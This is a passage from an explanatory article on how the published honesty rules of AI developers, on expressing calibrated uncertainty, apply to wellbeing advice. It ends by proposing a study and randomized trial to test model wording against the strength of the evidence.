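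AI developers have published similar rules for their models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes a model that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", even where the evidence points away from an official body's position. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI instructs its models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty would or should affect what a user does. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, a hedged right answer below it, and a confident wrong answer last.

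That ranking works well for questions with a definite answer, such as the date of a battle. It is harder to apply to a meditation app, because the uncertainty is in the research as well as the model. "This may help a little" is more accurate than "this helps", though it could look like a hedged version of the same claim. Training that rewarded the firmer sentence would teach the model to overstate weak evidence.

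Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its models follow these rules when they give wellbeing advice. Researchers could ask the models about practices with different levels of evidence and compare the wording of each reply with the practice's GRADE rating. They could then run a trial that randomly assigns people with low mood to one of the three answers above, and record who tried an app, paid for one or saw a doctor, and how everyone felt two months later. The trial would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two of the answers.
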